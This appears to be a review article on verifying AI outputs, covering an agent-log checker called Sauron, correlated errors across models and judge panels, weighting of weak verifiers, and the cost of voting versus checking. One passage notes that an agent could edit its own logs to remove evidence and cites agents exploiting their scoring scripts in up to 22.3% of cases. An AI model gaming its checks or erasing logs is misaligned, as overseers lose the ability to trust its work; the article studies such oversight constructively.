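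The team compared Sauron with four other systems, all using GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model. The first test used 100 runs by a personal assistant agent, for which people had judged whether each of 2,586 requirements was met. Its F1 score measures how well a system finds the unmet requirements. The second test used 637 pairs of runs, each with a clean run and a version containing a planted fault, such as an invented claim or an action that silently failed.

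| System | Evidence it uses besides the agent's reply | F1 | Planted faults detected | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Log and final state | 0.96 | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 52% | 43% |
| Archipelago | Changes between states | 0.92 | 58% | 50% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Log and final state | 0.52 | 78% | 42% |
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | 51% | 68% |

Autorubric, which relied on the agent's reply, flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. Gandalf and Archipelago did nearly as well as Sauron on the first test but poorly on the second, where many faults were visible only in the log.

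Agent-as-a-Judge's results suggest that access to the log is not enough. Given the complete log, Autorubric detected 84% of the faults and flagged 13% of the clean runs, while Gandalf detected 74% and flagged 7%. But on runs where the agent's claims contradicted the final state, both still flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. Sauron's detection rate on these runs was 90 percentage points above its false-alarm rate.

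On a smaller set of requirements, Sanayei and colleagues removed parts of Sauron to see what each contributed. Removing the log lowered its F1 score by 0.15, and removing the separate check of each claim against its source lowered it by 0.03. Giving the model the whole log, instead of letting it search for the relevant parts, raised the score by 0.01 and tripled the cost.

Real faults were harder to find than planted ones. On TRAIL, a collection of agent logs in which people marked the errors, Sauron located 73% of the errors in general assistant tasks and 43% of those in programming tasks. It identified both the location and the type for 44% of the errors in assistant tasks and 10% in programming tasks. It did better than the two systems it was compared with, but cost two to three times as much.

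Sauron's verdicts on the 100 assistant runs differed from the human verdicts 65 times. All but three of these disagreements were about how to read the requirement, not what had happened. In 48 of them, Sauron applied the requirement more strictly than people did, for instance by failing a run over one subordinate clause. Clearer requirements might settle such cases, but more evidence won't.

All the runs in the first two tests came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, in a simulated environment where the logs were complete. An agent that can edit its own logs, or act through a program that keeps none, could remove the evidence the check depends on. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of 13 leading models in which agents exploited a simpler kind of check, the scripts that scored their work, in up to 22.3% of cases, depending on the model.

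## Combining several models or several checks

A second checker helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of wrong outputs. If their misses are independent, 1% of wrong outputs pass both. If the second checker misses 80% of the wrong outputs that the first one misses, 8% pass both, so the second check removes only a fifth of the errors the first one left.

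Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share that passes both as

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. In the example, 8% corresponds to a correlation of 0.78.

The formula also helps in choosing a second checker. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of errors pass both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering both miss rates to 15% at the original correlation reduces it to 6.8%.

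Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they used probes to read true-or-false verdicts from the internal states of 15 open models. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs. Disagreement between the two models in a pair exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

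### How far models' errors overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often models chose the same wrong answer. When two of the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 12.7%.

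Errors overlapped more between models from the same company. They also overlapped more when models were more accurate, even after the researchers allowed for company and, where known, size and design. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, that model overrated weaker ones, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

These models are now old, but newer ones also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

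Manrique and colleagues blame the shared errors, but unequal ability must also have contributed, because the models' scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% and their votes counted equally. The vote still beat the average model by almost ten percentage points, so it would have helped someone who didn't know which model was best.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' view that the models collectively know the answers.

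A panel of judges can also be little or no better than its best member. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best judge 71.8%. On two similar sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

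Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1) · r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. It can never exceed 1/r, or about 2.6, however many similar judges join. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and their unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. People disagree about many of these items too, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings.

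### A ceiling on choosing among answers

When every model in a group is wrong, there is no right answer to choose. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this to set a limit on any system that returns one member's answer, whether it takes a vote or uses a *router*, which picks a model for each question. If β is the co-failure rate, the share of questions on which every model is wrong, the system's accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, so it can beat the best member by at most that member's error rate minus β. In the Colombian study, the best model missed 9.5% of the questions and all 15 models missed the same 1.6%, so a perfect choice would have gained 7.9 points over the best model, while the vote lost 6.2.

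The average correlation between pairs of models does not determine a group's co-failure rate, though developers often judge groups by it. The table shows two invented groups of three models, A, B and C, each tested on 100 questions.

| Questions | Models that are wrong in group 1 | Models that are wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | none | A, B and C |
| 25 | A and B | A |
| 25 | A and C | B |
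| 25 | B and C | C |
| **Co-failure rate** | **0%** | **25%** |

In both groups, every model is wrong on 50 questions and every pair is wrong together on 25, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. But the ceilings differ, at 100% for group 1 and 75% for group 2. A high ceiling also does not guarantee that voting will work. If each question has two options, a vote gets 25 questions right in group 1 and 75 in group 2.

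Chen measured the co-failure rate of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on MATH-500. A separate run used questions from GPQA Diamond without their answer options.

| Test | Questions that every model missed | Co-failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2% to 22.0% |

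The intervals are wide because there were so few questions that every model got wrong. For MATH-500, a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. When the 79 science questions included their answer options, there were almost no co-failures, since in a large group some model is likely to pick the right option by luck.

The MATH-500 figure may be too high. The best of the 67 models scored 83.6%, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on the same collection in Loo's study. Some of the 17 failures may therefore come from length limits or errors in extracting the answers. Five language models marked the free-response answers, so marking errors could also have affected the second figure.

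Most of the possible gain is hard to obtain. On a mix of easier questions, a perfect router over 15 models would have scored 4.4 points higher than the best single model. Chen tried four real routers, and the most successful captured about 9% of that gain, a result that could be due to chance. Another router used GPT-5-mini to choose, which sent every question to the model that was best overall.

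### When other models help

Combining models works better when they are about equally good. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models with very different scores. On a hard test, a simple vote was on average ten points less accurate than the best member of the group. Chen then compared groups of models of similar accuracy with repeated samples from the best of them. With three answers each, the mixed group was more accurate in all 60 ways of splitting the data, by 2.7 points on average. On MATH-500, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

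Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports larger gains. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Then Qwen and three models from other companies each solved the problem once, without seeing those solutions, and their most common answer determined which of the 12 was returned.

| How the answer was chosen | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among the 12 solutions | 36.7% | 65.4% | 33.3% | 43.8% |
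| Qwen's own scores | 30.0% | 62.2% | 26.3% | 43.9% |
| Panel of four models | 56.7% | 72.6% | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Perfect choice | 56.7% | 79.1% | 53.0% | 48.9% |

The 20-point gain on AIME amounts to six of 30 problems, and the gain on GPQA could be due to chance. Part of the advantage may come from the panel having better members rather than from their making different errors. The panel's own most common answer was right on 70.0% of the AIME problems, far more than Qwen's vote. But Liu also reports an advantage when the models were matched for accuracy. The GPQA scores are surprisingly low, given that the models in Chen's study averaged 66% on a selection of those questions with answer options.

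Liu also counted how often all four models gave the same wrong answer, an error that comparing their answers cannot detect. This happened on none of the AIME questions, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions.

Longer answers can be compared sentence by sentence. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) describes Finch-ZK, which rewords the prompt and sends the versions to several models. It then scores each sentence of the answer against their responses, much as SelfCheckGPT does with fresh samples from one model.

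On 847 human-labelled answers, the F1 score for detecting answers with errors was 65.1 when several models wrote the comparison samples and 62.0 when Claude 4 Sonnet wrote them all. The gain came mostly from fewer false alarms. The share of flagged answers that contained errors rose from 77.2% to 83.8%, while the share of faulty answers found rose only from 51.8% to 53.2%. On this test, the other models exposed few of the errors that one model repeats. The probe on a second model's internal states, described earlier, helped more with such errors but needs labelled training data.

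Goel and colleagues also used the comparisons to correct answers. This raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 71.7% to 75.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 68.2% to 76.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. A plain vote across models raised Llama's score to 73.7% but slightly lowered Claude's, to 71.2%, much as in the Colombian study, where voting with weaker models worsened a strong model's results.

### Weighting many weak verifiers

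Better checkers should have more influence. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, a method that combines 33 reward models and language-model judges. Weaver turns their scores into yes-or-no votes, discards uninformative checkers, estimates how accurate the others are, and weights their votes accordingly.

It estimates accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose three verifiers, A, B and C, make independent errors and are as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones. If two verifiers have accuracies a and b, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), so

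2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Suppose A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If a is A's accuracy, then (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so A is 90% accurate. The same calculation, which needs no labelled answers, gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

This calculation fails when errors coincide. If B and C share enough mistakes to agree 80% of the time, the calculation estimates B's accuracy at 97% and A's at only 75%, even though A is the most accurate. Weaver also assumes that errors are independent, so it can give too much weight to verifiers that make the same mistakes.

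It still worked well in the main test, in which Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question from MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and two parts of the MMLU family.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Vote over 100 answers | 72.2% |
| One highly rated reward model | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 91.9% |

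Weaver needs labels for about 1% of the test set, or five to ten questions with their answers, mainly to estimate what share of the generated answers is right. Learning the weights directly from so few labels gave accuracy 20.1% lower on average than learning them with labels for everything. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also describe a refinement that groups questions by their observed share of right answers, which requires labels for every question in the groups.

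Kohli found that weighting hardly helped. Even with the correct labels, it closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Weighting had less room to help in Kohli's study than in Weaver, because Kohli's judges had similar error rates, between 28% and 36% on the main test, while the success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by up to 37.5 points. Weighting can reduce the influence of a bad verifier but can't correct an error that all the verifiers make.

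Running all the verifiers on 100 answers to one GPQA question took about 35 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations). A model with 400 million parameters, trained to imitate Weaver's combined score, needed about 1 exaFLOP and kept 98.2% of the accuracy.

### More answers or more checking

Someone with a fixed budget can spend it on more answers and take a vote, or on fewer answers and check each one. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal cost. If each of S solutions gets V written checks, the cost, counted in solutions, is

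S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. With checks twice as long as solutions, four solutions with 32 checks each cost as much as 260 votes.

Earlier comparisons had ignored the computation used for checking, which made generative verifiers look more efficient than voting. When that computation was counted, voting did better on small compute budgets. The table shows how much more computation the verifier needed than voting did.

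| Model and test | To match voting's best result | To beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 128 times, for a 3.8% gain |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times, for a 1.7% gain |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times, for a 2.5% gain |

Adding solutions to the vote eventually stops helping, after about 128 solutions for the smallest model. Checking becomes the better use of extra computation only after that point. It helped most on hard problems, with a relative gain of up to 30%. As available computation grew, the best number of solutions rose faster than the best number of checks per solution. For the smallest model, ten times the computation should go towards about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

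In all these tests, the same model, sometimes with further training, wrote and checked the solutions. A stronger or more independent checker could become worthwhile with much less computation. In these tests, training the verifier reduced the computation needed by a factor of up to 16. Scorers that write nothing also need far less computation. As *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out, they need only one pass over each solution, while writing M checks for each of N solutions means generating N(1 + M) long texts, including the solutions.

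A third option is to let the model think longer the first time. *Think Again or Think Longer?* compared this with checking, using the small model Qwen3-4B on MATH-500.

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, limit of 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 4,313 |
| The same, then check every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 |
| The same, then check selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 |
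| One attempt, limit of 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 |

Checking seemed to add more than 16 points, but a longer first attempt did about as well and used 28% fewer tokens than selective checking. Many of the short attempts had failed only because they hit their length limit. A useful check should therefore beat a generator with a sensible length limit.

How a checker uses its tokens also matters. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, in which one component proposes errors in a proof and another validates them. With gpt-oss-120b on the 200 solutions of *Hard2Verify*, OSVerify caught 84.7% of invalid solutions while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. A vote over 16 ordinary verdicts caught 69.2%, and a single verdict caught 54.4%. OSVerify also beat voting at every equal token budget. Only 37 of the solutions were valid, so the 5% limit allowed one false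 rejection.

In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), voting over verdicts made results much worse. On altered solutions, one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores fell from 76.3% to 32.0%, which the paper attributes to votes reinforcing a wrong rule. That can't be the whole explanation if the scores are plain accuracies. If single verdicts are right 76.3% of the time on average, the model must be right more often than not on at least 52.6% of the items, so a large vote would get at least that share right. The sampling settings may also have differed.

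### An order for the checks

A system can save money by running cheap checks first and using their results to decide which outputs need expensive ones. In the order below, each check is also meant to catch errors that the earlier ones tend to miss.

| Order | Check | Errors it is there to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the output complete, with a usable answer? | Cut-off and missing answers |
| 2 | Test suite, proof checker or other program, where one exists | Failures that can be computed |
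| 3 | Agreement among a few samples | Errors that vary |
| 4 | A different model of similar or greater accuracy | Errors that one model repeats |
| 5 | A written check of the reasoning, or of each claim against its source | Faulty steps and unsupported claims |
| 6 | An expert | Errors that the models share, and mistakes in the request |

A slow test suite or a long proof may have to move down the list, and a system without access to a second model would skip step 4.

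*Think Again or Think Longer?* supports the first step. Of 1,319 attempts at GSM8K problems, 38 ran out of tokens. Checking raised accuracy on those from 15.8% to 52.6%, but lowered it on the completed attempts from 95.7% to 94.6%. Using a simple rule based on features such as length and completion to choose which MATH-500 answers to check worked almost as well as using a trained language model (75.9% against 76.3%).

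For the second step, *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) found that formally checking each candidate selected better answers to cause-and-effect questions than voting, model confidence or judges did. These questions have many valid answers with different wording, which splits the vote. The study compared the checks as alternatives rather than running them in sequence.

Researchers have tested using disagreement between a model's answers to trigger further work. Chen had GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and sent the question to Claude Opus 4.8 when the answers disagreed too much. This was 11.4 points more accurate than sending randomly chosen questions at the same cost, but the advantage almost disappeared when Chen added noise to the agreement signal. *ReSolve* (2026) has the model read and extend its earlier solutions only when they disagree or lack an answer. Self-consistent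 errors pass the agreement check in both designs, so a system that must catch them has to send some unanimous answers to step 4 as well.

Some evidence supports filtering candidates before running a compute-intensive verifier. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), low-compute filters reduced the number of verifier calls from 64 to 58 and raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.0% to 47.6%. Adding a scoring rule reduced the calls to 54 and raised accuracy to 51.8%. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies a related policy, in which the system ranks candidates by a score that takes little compute but is unreliable, then decides whether to verify one or generate more.

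No study appears to have tested all six steps together, or whether a different model still finds many errors after the samples agree. False rejections add up with each check, so a failed early check should usually lead to a closer look rather than a rejection.

Someone building such a system can measure each step's value on outputs with known errors. Suppose 200 outputs are wrong and the first three steps catch 150. The fourth step should be judged on the other 50. If it catches 140 of the 200 when run alone but only five of those 50, it adds little, and the money may be better spent on step 5.
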